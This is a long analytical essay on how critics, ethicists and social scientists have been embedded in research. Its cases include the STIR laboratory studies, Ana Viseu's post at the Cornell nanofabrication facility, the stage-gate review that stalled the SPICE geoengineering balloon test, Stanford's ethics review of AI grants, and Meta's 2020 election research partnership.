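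BBSRC also let critics into its deliberations. It had set up a Bioscience for Society panel in 2004, after a national debate on GM crops, and Calvert served on it from 2011 to 2019. The panel helped persuade the council to appoint a social scientist to its governing body, and commented, often critically, on the council's strategic plans. After one meeting Calvert wrote in her notes, "This is where I have an influence on science." But the panel belonged to the unit that handled corporate communications, and members repeatedly had to argue that public engagement meant more than telling people about science. Calvert came to worry that the panel's existence gave everyone else at BBSRC an excuse to ignore social questions. The council disbanded it at the end of 2019, saying that all its panels should consider society's perspectives.

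Marris concedes that many institutions sincerely wanted to learn from GM, and that synthetic biologists had engaged with outsiders more than scientists in other fields had. Institutions could be both sincere and afraid, and without that fear the seven networks might have had no social scientists at all. Public money did not keep her quiet, since EPSRC supported the article in which she criticized it. Her hosts seem to have wanted to co-opt her as a critic but ended up marginalizing her.

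### Five rules for working together

The 2016 article by Balmer and colleagues gives advice based on these experiences. Some of the advice is for social scientists, but much of it is about how other people should change their behaviour.

| Rule | What it asks | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative experimentation | Both sides try new ways of working, with time and money set aside | The scientists, though a funder can demand their commitment in advance |
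| Taking risks | Social scientists try unfamiliar methods, such as art and design, and institutions protect those whose careers could suffer | Nobody for the methods; funders, universities and project leaders for the protection |
| Collaborative reflexivity | Everyone regularly discusses how the collaboration is going and whose work gets credit | The scientists |
| Discussing unshared goals | People say frankly what they want from the project, even where they disagree | Nobody at first, but the scientists may end the relationship |
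| Neighborliness | People stay close and respectful while dealing openly with conflict and unequal power | The scientists |

Three of the five rules therefore depend heavily on the host's goodwill. A biologist who thinks sociology is a waste of time will not regularly discuss how it feels to work with a sociologist. The first rule is the easiest to enforce, because Balmer and colleagues want funders to write the commitments into their calls and grants before any money arrives. Even then, scientists who are made to attend meetings may have no curiosity about the sociologists' work.

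Social scientists can control whether they take part. Balmer and colleagues say they must often refuse last-minute invitations, and that nobody has to "suffer unendingly" in a collaboration that isn't working. Bennett had reached a similar conclusion after SynBERC and the BIOFAB. But Calvert and Marris joined the government's planning group three months late, and if they had refused, the group would probably have written its chapter on acceptability without them. Balmer and colleagues also acknowledge that refusing is much easier for someone with a permanent post than for a junior researcher whose salary comes from a biologist's grant. Calvert eventually found a better solution, a European Research Council grant that paid for a team to study synthetic biology without depending on scientists' budgets.

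None of the rules would let a critic hold up a project. Balmer and colleagues recognize that some obstacles come from how universities, funders and governments distribute power, which courtesy in the laboratory will not change. EPSRC had already applied a stronger tool, a stage-gate, to a geoengineering test in 2011.

### Embedded ethics in 2026

A decade later, ethicists in Belgium reported much the same difficulties. In *Imagining an ethics for synthetic biology*, Aravind Paleri and Hens (2026) draw on a four-year research project and their work in POSSIBL, a large consortium of synthetic biology laboratories. They write that biotechnologists still often treat ethics as an afterthought, a matter of paperwork and approval committees, and that scientists don't take it very seriously but fear bans and strict regulation. Aravind Paleri and Hens want ethicists to be collaborators and not just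 consultants, which the British group had been asking for since at least 2015.

They had an advantage over many of their British predecessors because they set out to include ethics from the beginning of the project. But time limited them, since trust came less from formal meetings than from lunches, corridor conversations and solving problems together, and a single ethicist could not be in every laboratory. Aravind Paleri and Hens doubt that current funding would pay for one ethicist per laboratory, and they expect ethicists to have only a limited effect on how projects are funded.

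They say less than Marris did about pressure to win over the public. Their hosts may have been more enlightened, or a short opinion article may have had no room for it. They describe a workshop with artists in which scientists handled fungi and discussed their responsibilities to other living things, but they do not mention anyone changing an experiment as a result.

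## Thirty laboratories with a social scientist in residence

The British and Belgian ethicists described their own collaborations but did not count how often these led a laboratory to change something. Erik Fisher, a researcher at Arizona State University, did count such changes. In 2009 he started the Socio-Technical Integration Research project (STIR), which placed social scientists and philosophers in laboratories to discuss decisions with researchers while they were making them. STIR tested whether these conversations could change technical practice, and Fisher later helped to make such change the standard for integration.

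Fisher had spent 33 months in an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado, trying to work out how to carry out the 2003 law that required nanotechnologists to integrate social concerns into their research. The STIR project was a shorter version of this work in other laboratories, with each study meant to last 12 weeks. Ten doctoral students were to visit two laboratories each, usually in different countries. Other researchers joined, and the project ended with 30 studies in 13 countries, in fields such as nanotechnology, synthetic biology and neuroscience.

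The grant record *Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR)* lists $543,030 from the National Science Foundation, or about $18,000 a study, though some students also had other funding. The visitors therefore depended on their hosts for access but not for a salary.

### The decision protocol

Fisher's approach is called midstream modulation. *Upstream* decisions come before a project begins. *Downstream* decisions come near its end, when it is late to change the research but still possible to influence how people use and regulate the results. The *midstream* is the daily work in between, and a *modulation* is a small adjustment to that work.

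*Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, a later study that used the method, describes how such an adjustment can develop. At first, values and assumptions influence a researcher's choices without her noticing. Talking with the visitor makes her aware of them, and she may then deliberately change something.

The visitors' main tool was a sheet of paper divided into four boxes, which the visitor and a researcher filled in together, again and again over several weeks. Stavrianakis, who took part in STIR before he resigned from SynBERC, recalls how Fisher taught it to the students with an example from Colorado. A doctoral student there had remarked that a material he worked with was "messy". Gorman, Calleja-López and colleagues (2013), in *Integrating Ethicists and Social Scientists into Cutting Edge Research and Technological Development*,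 describe what appears to be the same case and give the technical result. The four boxes work like this:

- *Opportunity* means a situation that calls for a decision. The student's remark raised the question of whether he should go on using the material.
- *Considerations* are whatever bears on the decision, including goals, values and worries. The laboratory director's design specified this material and no other, but it was messy and poorly suited to the experiment.
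- *Alternatives* are the available courses of action. After some weeks of discussion, the student arrived at a related compound that he had not thought of or tried before.
- *Outcomes* are what the researcher decides in light of the considerations. The student switched compounds. The yield rose, the process fouled the instruments less and was better for the environment, and the whole laboratory gained a new line of research.

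Fisher asked questions until the student realized that what he had taken as an instruction was a choice. Fisher did not tell him what to do or cite an ethical principle. It helped that the cleaner compound also worked better, so nobody had a reason to refuse it. Fisher's approach would have faced a harder test if the cleaner compound had produced a lower yield.

### The results

In his final report to the National Science Foundation, Fisher writes that researchers in 93 percent of the studies came to see their work differently and to think in new ways about its social context. They deliberated more about values in 83 percent of the studies and made practical changes to laboratory procedures or research directions in 66 percent.

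The visitors could use the protocol as much or as little as they liked. In 11 studies they often used it to structure their conversations, in 11 they seldom did, and in 8 they did not use it this way at all. Fisher gives most of the results as percentages, but the counts are easy to recover:

| Use of the protocol | Studies | More deliberation on values | Changed practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often | 11 | 10 or 11 | 11 (100%) |
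| Seldom | 11 | 10 or 11 | 9 (82%) |
| Often or seldom, combined | 22 | 21 (95%) | 20 (91%) |
| Not at all | 8 | 4 (50%) | 0 |
| All studies | 30 | 25 (83%) | 20 (67%) |

The percentages are consistent. Deliberation increased in 21 protocol studies and 4 others, which makes 25 out of 30, or Fisher's 83 percent. All 20 studies with changed practice used the protocol, and 20 out of 30 is two thirds. Fisher rounds down, so he gives 66 and 90 percent where the table has 67 and 91. The 93 percent who came to think differently must be 28 studies.

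This pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Ten of the 30 studies recorded no change in practice, including all eight that didn't use the protocol. If the protocol made no difference, the probability of that would be about 1 in 130,000. This figure overstates the evidence, because most students did two studies each and as few as four people may have done the eight. But even treating the 30 studies as 15 pairs gives a probability of only about 1 in 270.

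### What the laboratories changed

*STIR*, an annual report on the project (Fisher and Guston 2012), gives examples, some of which concern researchers' awareness that they are making decisions. A laboratory director told Shannon Conley, a political scientist, "We don't really make decisions around here." Conley later took a member of the same laboratory through the protocol, and at the end he said, "I guess this really is a decision!" This awareness matters because someone who thinks he only follows procedures has no reason to ask whether he should do something else.

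Other changes were practical. Conley's laboratory started a newsletter for patients. Another researcher was studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates, and had found none after the wet cycle. He then looked at the dry cycle, an idea that had come up in a protocol exercise, and it was much more revealing. Fisher's final report also describes a laboratory that found a new approach to a failed experiment and another that shortened a treatment process by nearly 15 hours.

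Daan Schuurbiers, a Dutch philosopher, visited one laboratory in the Netherlands and one in the United States to find out whether midstream modulation could make researchers reflect more critically (*What happens in the Lab*, 2011). He distinguished first-order learning, in which researchers get better at what they already want to do, including working safely, from second-order learning, in which they question the values and assumptions behind the research. Some of the people he worked with noticed that their own views about the role of science in society were inconsistent.

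Schuurbiers's best-known practical result was that several people in a laboratory began wearing their lab coats again. They did so after he asked critical questions about ethics and safety at a laboratory presentation, which started a lively debate. One of them said he had already been thinking that he should, even if it raised eyebrows, so Schuurbiers made it easier for at least one researcher to do what he already believed was right. It is less clear that the four boxes helped, since the debate began with a presentation.

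A year and a half later, the director of his second laboratory said some of the changes had "stuck" and others had not. The director thought a change lasted only if it related to what the graduate student wanted from the research. This is one person's impression, but few of the other examples include any follow-up.

Most of the early evidence came from universities. Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer (2012) took the method into the biotechnology industry, where few people had examined whether it was appropriate. An "embedded humanist" met company researchers regularly to discuss the social and ethical aspects of their work. A company resembles an AI developer more closely than a university laboratory does, because its researchers also answer to managers who have a product to sell. Paul Ellwood, who ran the dishwasher study, concluded that the protocol had let the researcher consider a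 wider range of issues than his commercial partners were raising. This suggests that a visitor could help company researchers do the same.

Only one of these examples comes close to a laboratory's overall agenda. Federica Lucivero, a philosopher, told her hosts that they were justifying their long-term research with two contradictory visions. The director agreed there might be a tension and suggested it might be nearly time to reconsider the agenda. No laboratory in these examples canceled or postponed a project on ethical grounds.

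### What the numbers cannot show

Fisher let the visitors decide how to use the protocol, so the comparison between users and non-users is not an experiment. A student with welcoming hosts could go through the protocol with them every week, while one whose hosts kept canceling would soon have given up on it. Having welcoming hosts might then explain both the frequent use and the changes.

None of the eight studies without the protocol recorded even a small adjustment, which is also odd, because researchers change their procedures all the time, whether or not a philosopher is present. The protocol may have produced the changes, but it was also part of how they were measured, because it made people write down each decision and the options they considered. Without that weekly record of what changed and why, a student could easily have missed a change.

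The visitors also reported on their own effects, and a case from an environmental engineering laboratory shows how much the order of events in a report can matter. Bastien Miorin, a master's student, talked to a researcher there about how the laboratory disposed of nanomaterials. The researcher stopped throwing them in the municipal waste and called a meeting about whether to treat them as hazardous, but the group could not settle the question. In *STIR*, Fisher and Guston (2011) place the researcher's comment that the whole dialogue may have been a "waste of time" after this meeting. Their 2012 report places the comment at the start, soon before he changes his practice. The earlier version suggests that he doubted the change had been worth the trouble, while the later one suggests that the dialogue changed his mind. Both versions add that he went on to argue, with Miorin, that such discussions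 are valuable.

The waste case is still among the better examples, because the researcher accepted some inconvenience to benefit people outside the laboratory. Most of the other changes required little of the hosts. The laboratories chose which changes to accept, so the 20 successes show that visitors can bring about changes that researchers are willing to make, but not what happens when a visitor wants something the laboratory does not.

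### Fisher's case for leaving the decision to the scientists

Fisher designed the project this way deliberately. At the training workshop in January 2009, he told the students that scientists were "highly autonomous" and that attempts to steer them from outside or above had been "ineffective". He wanted to learn what would change the way scientists govern themselves. He also wanted to disprove the idea that social scientists slow research down.

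A researcher who knows that the visitor can't stop her experiment has less reason to hide a doubtful decision from him, which is a good practical argument for giving visitors no such power. One of the biologists whom Stavrianakis studied had been reluctant to talk because she expected "ethics" to be intrusive and misguided, but she later said that she could imagine ethics and science working well together. Fisher and Guston also advised visitors not to think of themselves as more ethically enlightened than their hosts, which probably made the visitors easier to work with.

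Stavrianakis thinks the sacrifice was too great, and his example comes from a laboratory in Basel, Switzerland. People there told him that ethical questions were important, but they associated such questions with stem cells, whereas they worked with bacteria and cell parts. Giovanni, a postdoctoral researcher, was improving a way to make the precursor of an antibiotic against drug-resistant infections. Under "opportunity", Stavrianakis wrote down the problem of getting the drug to market. The main consideration was that few drug companies invested in antibiotics, though Giovanni expected them to invest once resistance became serious. As alternatives, Giovanni suggested making enough of the product for clinical trials to attract a drug company, or approaching cosmetics companies, because the drug also worked against acne.

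Stavrianakis typed up the sheet and gave Giovanni a copy, hoping it would provoke further thought. About a week later, Giovanni said that a large local drug company had recruited him.

The protocol had worked as a description, but Giovanni already knew his options, and moving from a global health problem to an acne treatment did not trouble him. A more forceful critic might have asked whether selling a new antibiotic for acne would breed the resistance that made it valuable. The protocol allowed Stavrianakis to add that to the considerations, so some of the fault may lie in how he used it. But he felt that his role was to act as a mirror. He calls himself an "actant", a term from the sociology of science for anything whose actions modify other things, whether or not it thinks. He writes that STIR's justification was to modify research in some way, "but relative to what purpose?"

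He brought out a blank sheet more than a hundred times in Basel, so his study was presumably among the 11 that used the protocol often. All 11 recorded a change in practice, but his article does not mention one in Basel. Either he did not think it worth mentioning, or the project counted something as a change that he would not have.

The disagreement became open at a workshop in the summer of 2010. Schuurbiers described a student who had decided to clone a mouse gene instead of a human one, because where the gene comes from "is a bit ethical". Schuurbiers considered this second-order learning. Fisher found it potentially interesting but asked whether the concern had lasted or affected anything later. "If there are consequences, I care," he said. Schuurbiers admitted he had only hunches.

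Fisher was right to ask, because almost anyone can get a scientist to say something thoughtful once. But if a question counts only when it changes the work at the bench, a visitor has little incentive to ask whether the work is worth doing, since the most likely answer would change nothing within 12 weeks. Stavrianakis concludes that ELSI researchers had been too far outside the science, while STIR's visitors were confined by its norms. Fisher seems to have taken this concern seriously. He told Stavrianakis that the "tragedy" might be "that we're simply doing the modern project better".

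### Ana Viseu at the Cornell NanoScale Facility

Ana Viseu was the resident social scientist at the Cornell NanoScale Facility from 2004 to 2007, much longer than the three months or so that Fisher's visitors stayed. Outside researchers come to the facility to make very small devices. It had about 30 full-time staff and more than $100 million worth of equipment, and led a national network of such laboratories. The National Science Foundation had asked applicants for the network's grant to consider social and ethical issues, and Viseu's job was part of the response. *Caring for nanotechnology* (Viseu 2015) describes how little she could do in that job.

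When one social scientist interviewed for her post, the director asked whether it was too early to study the social implications of nanotechnology, and then asked her to name them. At her first staff meeting someone introduced her as the "ethics coordinator", though she was not an ethicist. To learn the work, she spent three nights in the cleanroom with a colleague. The day after the first night, people complimented her on how she had done. That evening her colleague told her that the director was delighted and would list her visit in the annual review as an outreach activity.

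Conley had done much the same thing in her genetics laboratory, where people at first suspected her of looking for damaging information. According to Gorman and colleagues, she learned to copy DNA so well that a researcher photographed her results as a model for others. Her hosts then let her lead a meeting on responsible innovation. Both women gained some acceptance through their technical skill, but only Conley's hosts seem to have treated it as a reason to listen to her on other subjects.

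One episode at Cornell comes close to a direct, if unplanned, test of Fisher's approach. The staff were discussing how to make training videos that would prevent accidents with the equipment. Viseu suggested asking the users which machines gave them trouble. In the protocol's terms, she had found an opportunity, added a consideration and proposed an alternative, all to serve the facility's own goal of safety. The room went silent. A colleague said there were "so many problems with that", and the manager allowed that they might talk to users who were "accommodating", which would have left out the people most likely to have an accident. Fisher's approach gives a visitor no way to overcome this resistance, because the visitor can only make suggestions.

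Regular use of a protocol might have helped by getting her colleagues used to such questions. But no protocol could have changed the fact that the facility paid Viseu's salary, or that she was the only social scientist on the staff. When she discussed her observations of the facility in a talk, the director warned staff at a meeting to be careful what they said around her. Her managers insisted that she maintain an online database of publications on nanotechnology and society, though she objected that other groups were already doing this better. The database was easy to quantify, and it became the main item on her work in the yearly reports to the funder. Near the end of her time there, the facility refused to give her a copy of its original grant proposal, but also asked her to stay another six months.

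Viseu calls the job itself "designed to fail", though she does not think her managers were unhappy with her. She thinks policymakers wanted social scientists to look after nanotechnology without disturbing it. She waited eight years after leaving to publish this, until she felt it was safe for her career and her former colleagues. Someone in the same position today, with a contract to renew, would be unlikely to publish such an account, so published accounts probably understate how often these jobs go wrong. Viseu says that many people, mostly women, told her similar stories after her talks.

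Viseu proposes hiring teams instead of individuals, paying them from funds the host does not control, letting them set their own activities, and having other social scientists evaluate the results. Fisher's project met some of these conditions, because its visitors had outside money and a network of colleagues to compare notes with. The project gave them no say in the host's decisions, and Viseu does not ask for that either.

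She would prefer more independent funding for social science, with no duty to join a technical project. She thinks this unlikely and would settle for something like the genome project's separate ethics grants, with more autonomy. Those grants had faults, but they paid for important critical scholarship. She is not sure that nanotechnology funding has done the same, and she has seen remarkably little criticism of how that field is funded. A scholar with a separate ethics grant could have written freely about the Cornell facility but would not have been in the room when the staff discussed the training videos.

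## The British geoengineering test and its review panel

Fisher's visitors could only make suggestions. In 2011 EPSRC, one of the research councils that funded British synthetic biology, went further and withheld the money for a geoengineering experiment until the researchers had answered a panel of outsiders. Companies that develop new products call this a *stage-gate*, a checkpoint that a project may not pass until it meets stated conditions.

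The experiment was part of Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE), a £1.6 million project that EPSRC and two other research councils funded. Its researchers were studying whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Volcanic eruptions sometimes cool the Earth this way. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, global temperatures temporarily fell by about half a degree Celsius.

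Doing the same thing on purpose could be dangerous. Owen (2014), who helped design the stage-gate, lists the main worries in *Solar Radiation Management and the Governance of Hubris*. The particles could disturb rainfall, including tropical monsoons, and temperatures could rise quickly if the injections stopped. Opponents also feared that the prospect of a technical fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

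One way to deliver the particles would be to pump them up a 20-kilometer pipe hanging from a giant balloon. The SPICE team planned to test a smaller version. *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation* (Stilgoe, 2015) describes a tethered helium balloon one kilometer up, with a hose that would release about 150 liters of water, or two bathtubs full. The water would come out as a fine mist and evaporate before it reached the ground. The engineers mainly wanted to see how the balloon and hose moved in the wind. The universities' ethics committees approved the test with little or no comment.

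### The panel and its five criteria

SPICE came out of a workshop in March 2010, where scientists devised projects over a few intensive days and reviewers judged them on the spot. People at the workshop knew geoengineering was a sensitive subject and proposed that funding for the outdoor test depend on an independent review. That autumn, the funders, the SPICE team and several social scientists met to choose the review's questions, but they struggled to agree. Owen then drew up criteria with EPSRC.

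He based them on *responsible innovation*, a framework he was developing with colleagues who included Stilgoe and Fisher. Under this framework, researchers should anticipate what their work could lead to, reflect on their own purposes and assumptions, include other people in the discussion, and respond to what they learn. Responding is the most demanding, because a team can do the other three without changing its work.

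The panel met in June 2011. Macnaghten (2023), the social scientist who chaired it, lists its five members in *Practising responsibility at a UK Funding body*: an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, a member from civil society and two social scientists. On each criterion, the panel could recommend a pass, a pass after more work by the team, or a fail. The research councils kept the final decision.

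| Criterion | Verdict | What the panel still wanted |
|---|---|---|
| The test is safe, and the team has identified and managed the main risks | Pass | Nothing further for the verdict |
| The test complies with regulations | Pass | Nothing |
| The team explains the project's nature and purpose clearly to outsiders, and has taken advice on how to do so | Pass pending more work | A communication plan that drew on talks with the public and interested groups |
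| The team has described possible future uses and their effects, and has a way to review them | Pass pending more work | More thought about how the test might lead to full-scale use, and the social and ethical consequences |
| The team has ways to learn what the public and interested groups think | Pass pending more work | Serious engagement with interested groups |

The panel's conditions concerned the purpose of the test, and it had no objection to the water or the balloon. At the start of the meeting, the councils told the panel that it could not discuss whether they should have funded SPICE at all. Owen called this "a distinct limitation".

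### The public dialogue

The panel already had some evidence of what the public thought. Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues had run workshops for the review with 32 people in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham, which they describe in *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (2013). Recruiters approached people in public places and invited them to discuss responses to climate change, without mentioning geoengineering.

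Each workshop lasted a day and a half. On the first day, participants discussed climate change and learned about four kinds of geoengineering, including putting particles in the stratosphere. For homework, they explained what they had learned to a friend or relative. On the second day, they heard about the SPICE test, wrote questions about it and put them to an engineer from the project.

Almost all participants were willing to let the test go ahead, but very few were comfortable with using particles to cool the planet. They wanted the test to be safe and the researchers to be open with people living nearby. They also wanted funders to give ethics and governance as much weight as science and engineering. Some reasonably asked why anyone would test a delivery system before finding out whether the technique itself worked.

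People can consistently accept a trial with water while disliking the technology it might lead to, but their answers may also have depended on which of the two they had in mind. Pidgeon and colleagues noticed that the discussions were broadly negative at the end of the first day and became more mixed on the second, when the subject was a limited engineering test. In a later study, Macnaghten and a colleague asked discussion groups to consider what kind of world geoengineering might bring about. Owen reports that even participants who at first accepted the technology under certain conditions came to doubt that anyone could meet them. Some were skeptical of even limited research.

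A group of 32 people also cannot represent a country, and the study was not meant to cover campaigners, businesses or regulators. The SPICE team was supposed to consult these groups itself. The panel accepted that the workshops had met the part of the fifth criterion that concerned the public, but the other part was still unmet. It also used the findings to set conditions. For example, participants had asked what would come after the test, so the panel told the team to keep its account of risks and ethics under review as a "living document".

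### Why the balloon never flew

On September 26, 2011, after meeting with Owen, Macnaghten and members of the SPICE team, the councils postponed the test planned for October. The same day, they received a letter from more than 50 campaign groups demanding that they cancel the project. The groups called the project "a dangerous distraction" from cutting emissions and feared it would signal to other countries that Britain was looking for an alternative.

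The panel was mainly responsible for the postponement. It had set its conditions in June, three months before the letter arrived, so the letter could not have prompted them. EPSRC publicly gave the panel's advice as its reason for postponing, though campaigners had criticized the project in public and the councils may have had other reasons to be careful.

The later cancellation is harder to explain. While the team was working on the conditions, its lead scientist, Matt Watson of the University of Bristol, learned of a patent application for the balloon and hose system. A mentor at the 2010 workshop had filed it shortly before the workshop, naming two SPICE scientists as inventors. An internal EPSRC review found no evidence that anyone had broken the councils' rules on conflicts of interest. But SPICE members had agreed not to profit from the project's results, and many were uncomfortable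 about the application.

The team called off the test in May 2012. The Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, published the scientists' explanations in *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012). Watson gave three reasons: the lack of international agreements on geoengineering, the patent, and the time it would take to discuss both properly. The test was losing value as the project went on, so he thought any further postponement would amount to cancellation.

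Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer on the team, said that EPSRC had never given them the go-ahead and that "we've decided we've had enough of waiting". He defended the patent as normal practice in engineering. Pidgeon and colleagues, by contrast, attribute the cancellation mainly to the patent.

These accounts are more compatible than they first appear. According to Owen, Watson learned of the patent only after the postponement, through discussions that the stage-gate had prompted. Without the gate, the team would probably have flown the balloon in October 2011 and found out about the patent afterward. The delay also lasted beyond the period when the test would have been worth doing. But the panel did not fail the test on any criterion, and none of the five criteria covered ownership of the technology. The panel delayed the test, and the scientists gave up because of both the delay and the patent.

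The campaigners' role in the cancellation is the least certain. Neither Watson nor Hunt mentioned them, but Jane Long, an American scientist who praised the decision, referred to public concerns. The letter may also have made EPSRC slower to give its approval.

The review may also have changed how some of the scientists saw their work. Watson said he personally found the test "somewhat premature", though many of his colleagues disagreed. EPSRC said the process had encouraged the team to think about future uses of the technology, and that the team had become concerned about governance and ownership. However, EPSRC was describing the success of its own process, and Watson did not say whether he had held this view before the review.

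### The case against stopping a harmless test

The most obvious objection is that nobody thought the test was dangerous. Owen describes a proposal by the researchers Edward Parson and David Keith that governments declare a moratorium on large experiments but let small ones proceed under existing regulations, perhaps with modest new requirements. The SPICE test would easily have qualified as small.

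In *Geoengineering Tensions*, Currie worries about the effect on other scientists. Geoengineering is already an unattractive career choice because it is speculative, requires several disciplines to work together and eventually depends on outdoor experiments. If a well-funded project can't spray water over a field, ambitious researchers and their funders may conclude that the subject is a "bad bet". Governments facing a climate emergency might then use a technology that few competent people have studied, or reject one that would have helped.

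This argument about incentives is plausible, but Currie offers it as a potential effect and does not show that researchers left the field. Losing the test did little direct harm to SPICE. Hunt said almost all of the project was continuing as normal and that his team would study the effect of wind on a kite string instead. John Shepherd, who had chaired the Royal Society's 2009 report on geoengineering, thought it a shame to lose the test but called it "an optional extra" to more important work.

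Another objection is that the review encouraged the controversy it was supposed to handle. University committees had approved the test almost without comment, but a special panel then spent months asking what it meant for the future of the planet. Anyone who heard this might reasonably suspect the test was more dangerous than it looked.

Stilgoe replies that the test was controversial because of its purpose. The researchers had called it the first field test of a geoengineering technology in the UK. He compares it to trials of genetically modified crops in France. Scientists conducted thousands of these before 1996 with little public interest, but over the next decade the trials became the focus of an argument about the future of farming, and activists destroyed some of them. He thinks an outdoor test of a new technology is also an experiment on society, so people outside science should help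 decide the conditions for it.

Macnaghten makes a similar point by describing the same event in two ways, as a balloon spraying water over Cambridgeshire and as the country's first field trial of climate engineering. He thinks discussing only physical risk misleads people because it leaves out the second description. Owen argues that research and eventual use are too closely connected to govern separately. He would have applied the same questions earlier, in 2009 and 2010, when the councils were deciding whether to fund geoengineering research and what kind to fund.

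All three men helped develop the framework behind the criteria, so they were defending their own work. Their replies explain well why people cared about a test involving two bathtubs of water. They are less convincing on why the test had to wait so long, since most of Pidgeon's participants would have allowed it and the panel had asked only for more preparation. If the councils had given themselves a deadline, they would have had to approve the test or explain their refusal. Without one, the delay had much the same effect as a refusal, and nobody had to justify it.

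### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

In 2020 a group at Stanford University began using a similar gate for AI research. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) describe its first year in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*. Under US federal rules, institutional review boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. Many AI projects do not count as research on people, so they may get no ethical review.

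The new review covers researchers who apply for grants from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). It works as follows:

1. Applicants attach a statement, usually about a page long, on the risks their project poses to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. They also explain how the project's design will reduce these risks.
2. HAI judges the proposals on their merits and picks the ones it would like to fund.
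3. At least two members of a faculty panel, which includes computer scientists, philosophers, doctors and sociologists, read each of these proposals.
4. The panel either recommends the project or asks the applicants to respond to its concerns, more than once if necessary.
5. HAI makes the final decision and releases no money until the review is complete.

In early versions, applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organizers began requiring them to say what they would do about it.

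One team proposed AI tutors designed to keep students engaged over the long term. The panel warned that the system might learn to focus on the students who were easiest to keep engaged and neglect those most likely to drop out. The team promised to test the system with diverse groups and to consult experts on educational equity throughout the project. Another team wanted to detect stress at work, which could help an oppressive employer spy on its staff. After talking with the panel, the researchers agreed to explain the privacy protections in every paper they published. This safeguard is weaker because an employer who later buys a commercial version would not need to read the papers.

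The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. For 26 of the small projects, panelists raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned.

In a survey of applicants for the small grants, 58 percent said the process had influenced the design of their project, as did 67 percent of those whom the panel had asked to respond. The published chart shows that these percentages represent 15 of 26 respondents overall and four of the six who had to respond. Because the sample was small, the journal version, *Ethics and society review*, by Bernstein and colleagues, gives a wide margin of error for the overall figure, from 37 to 77 percent.

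The interviews suggest a smaller effect. Of 16 researchers, only four could name a concrete change they had made, though six others said it was too early in their projects to tell. The largest change was in an engineering project on buildings, where a strong reaction from the panel led the team to consider making privacy its main research question. That would change the research agenda, which few of the critics in laboratories managed to do. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure anyone's attitudes before the review, and that a few people had applied to the program because it included a review.

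All the respondents were willing to go through the review again, and 73 percent thought it had made public criticism of their project less likely. This is a good result if the review led them to fix real problems. But it also means researchers may value the panel partly as protection from criticism, as some bioethicists had expected genome scientists to value the ELSI program.

Stanford's panel can advise HAI not to fund a project, an option the SPICE panel lacked. It treats this as a last resort and never did it in the first year. The approvals alone don't show whether most of the projects needed only modest changes or the panel was too willing to accept promises. Bernstein and colleagues say they have not yet brought in community members, whereas the British panel had a civil society member and the results of a public dialogue.

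The review has continued well beyond its trial year. Stanford HAI (2024) told the National Science Foundation that the review had covered more than 160 proposals, over 250 researchers and $67 million in research funds. One team developing software to predict whether new chemicals are toxic realized that someone could use it to design poisons. The panel pushed for stronger precautions. The researchers consulted policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the panel for help. In response, the organizers developed a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. They say they tell the funder when a project's risks outweigh its benefits, but they do not report how often this has happened.

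Applicants still had to go through ethics review in the 2026 round of grants, which had an August deadline. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* offers up to $75,000 per project, requires a one-page ethics statement and lists the panel's recommendation among the selection criteria.

Hunt explained why such a gate works when he said of EPSRC, "It's their money so we can't spend it" without permission. AI companies that pay for their own research have no such funder, but Bernstein and colleagues suggest that these companies could require a review before giving a team interns or new staff positions. That could give an ethics panel some power over individual teams, but the executives who created the rule could waive it for a project they badly wanted.

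## Critics inside technology companies: Meta and Google

Critics inside a private company work on terms the company will accept. Around the time of the 2020 US election, Meta and Google had critics working on nearly opposite terms. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let 17 university researchers study its effects on voters without paying them. Google employed its critics in a group called Ethical AI and lost both of the group's leaders within three months. AI developers face similar choices about pay and publication when they admit outside safety researchers.

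### The terms of Meta's election study

Academics had reason to be wary of Meta. Mathew Ingram wrote in CJR in August 2023 that a data-sharing project the company launched in 2018 had produced very little usable information, some of it flawed. Meta had also disabled some researchers' accounts.

In 2020 Meta's researchers proposed a new study to Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who chose 15 more academics. Meta put $20 million into the project, but the academics decided to take none of it as pay. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, explains in Hendrix's interview *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023) that they expected intense scrutiny and wanted no financial stake in the results.

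*First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes the terms on which academics worked with Meta. Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. It could not censor findings, and the academics who led each paper had the final say over its text. The team also registered its hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, so that anyone could compare the plan with the published paper and see whether an awkward result had been left out.

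Two further rules limited the involvement of Meta's management. Employees outside the research team were not supposed to see results until shortly before publication. The academics also had their own public relations team and refused to meet with Meta's public relations team.

Wagner, the project's independent observer, spent more than 500 hours in its meetings, conducted 41 interviews, and could read emails, drafts and journal reviews. This was an improvement on the evidence from genomics and biology laboratories, where most of what we know about ethicists' work comes from the ethicists themselves.

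### "Independence by permission"

In an article in *Science*, Wagner called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path breaking". He still concluded that the project was not a model for future collaborations, because the academics had "independence by permission". They controlled how they analyzed and described the results, but Meta had a great deal of influence over what they could study.

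For example, the academics could ask some users to deactivate their accounts, or show them posts in a different order. Some also wanted to invent and test new features that might reduce polarization, but Meta refused to let them propose anything that would require new engineering. The company may have seen this as a practical objection, but such objections could rule out the experiments most likely to show that Facebook could be better.

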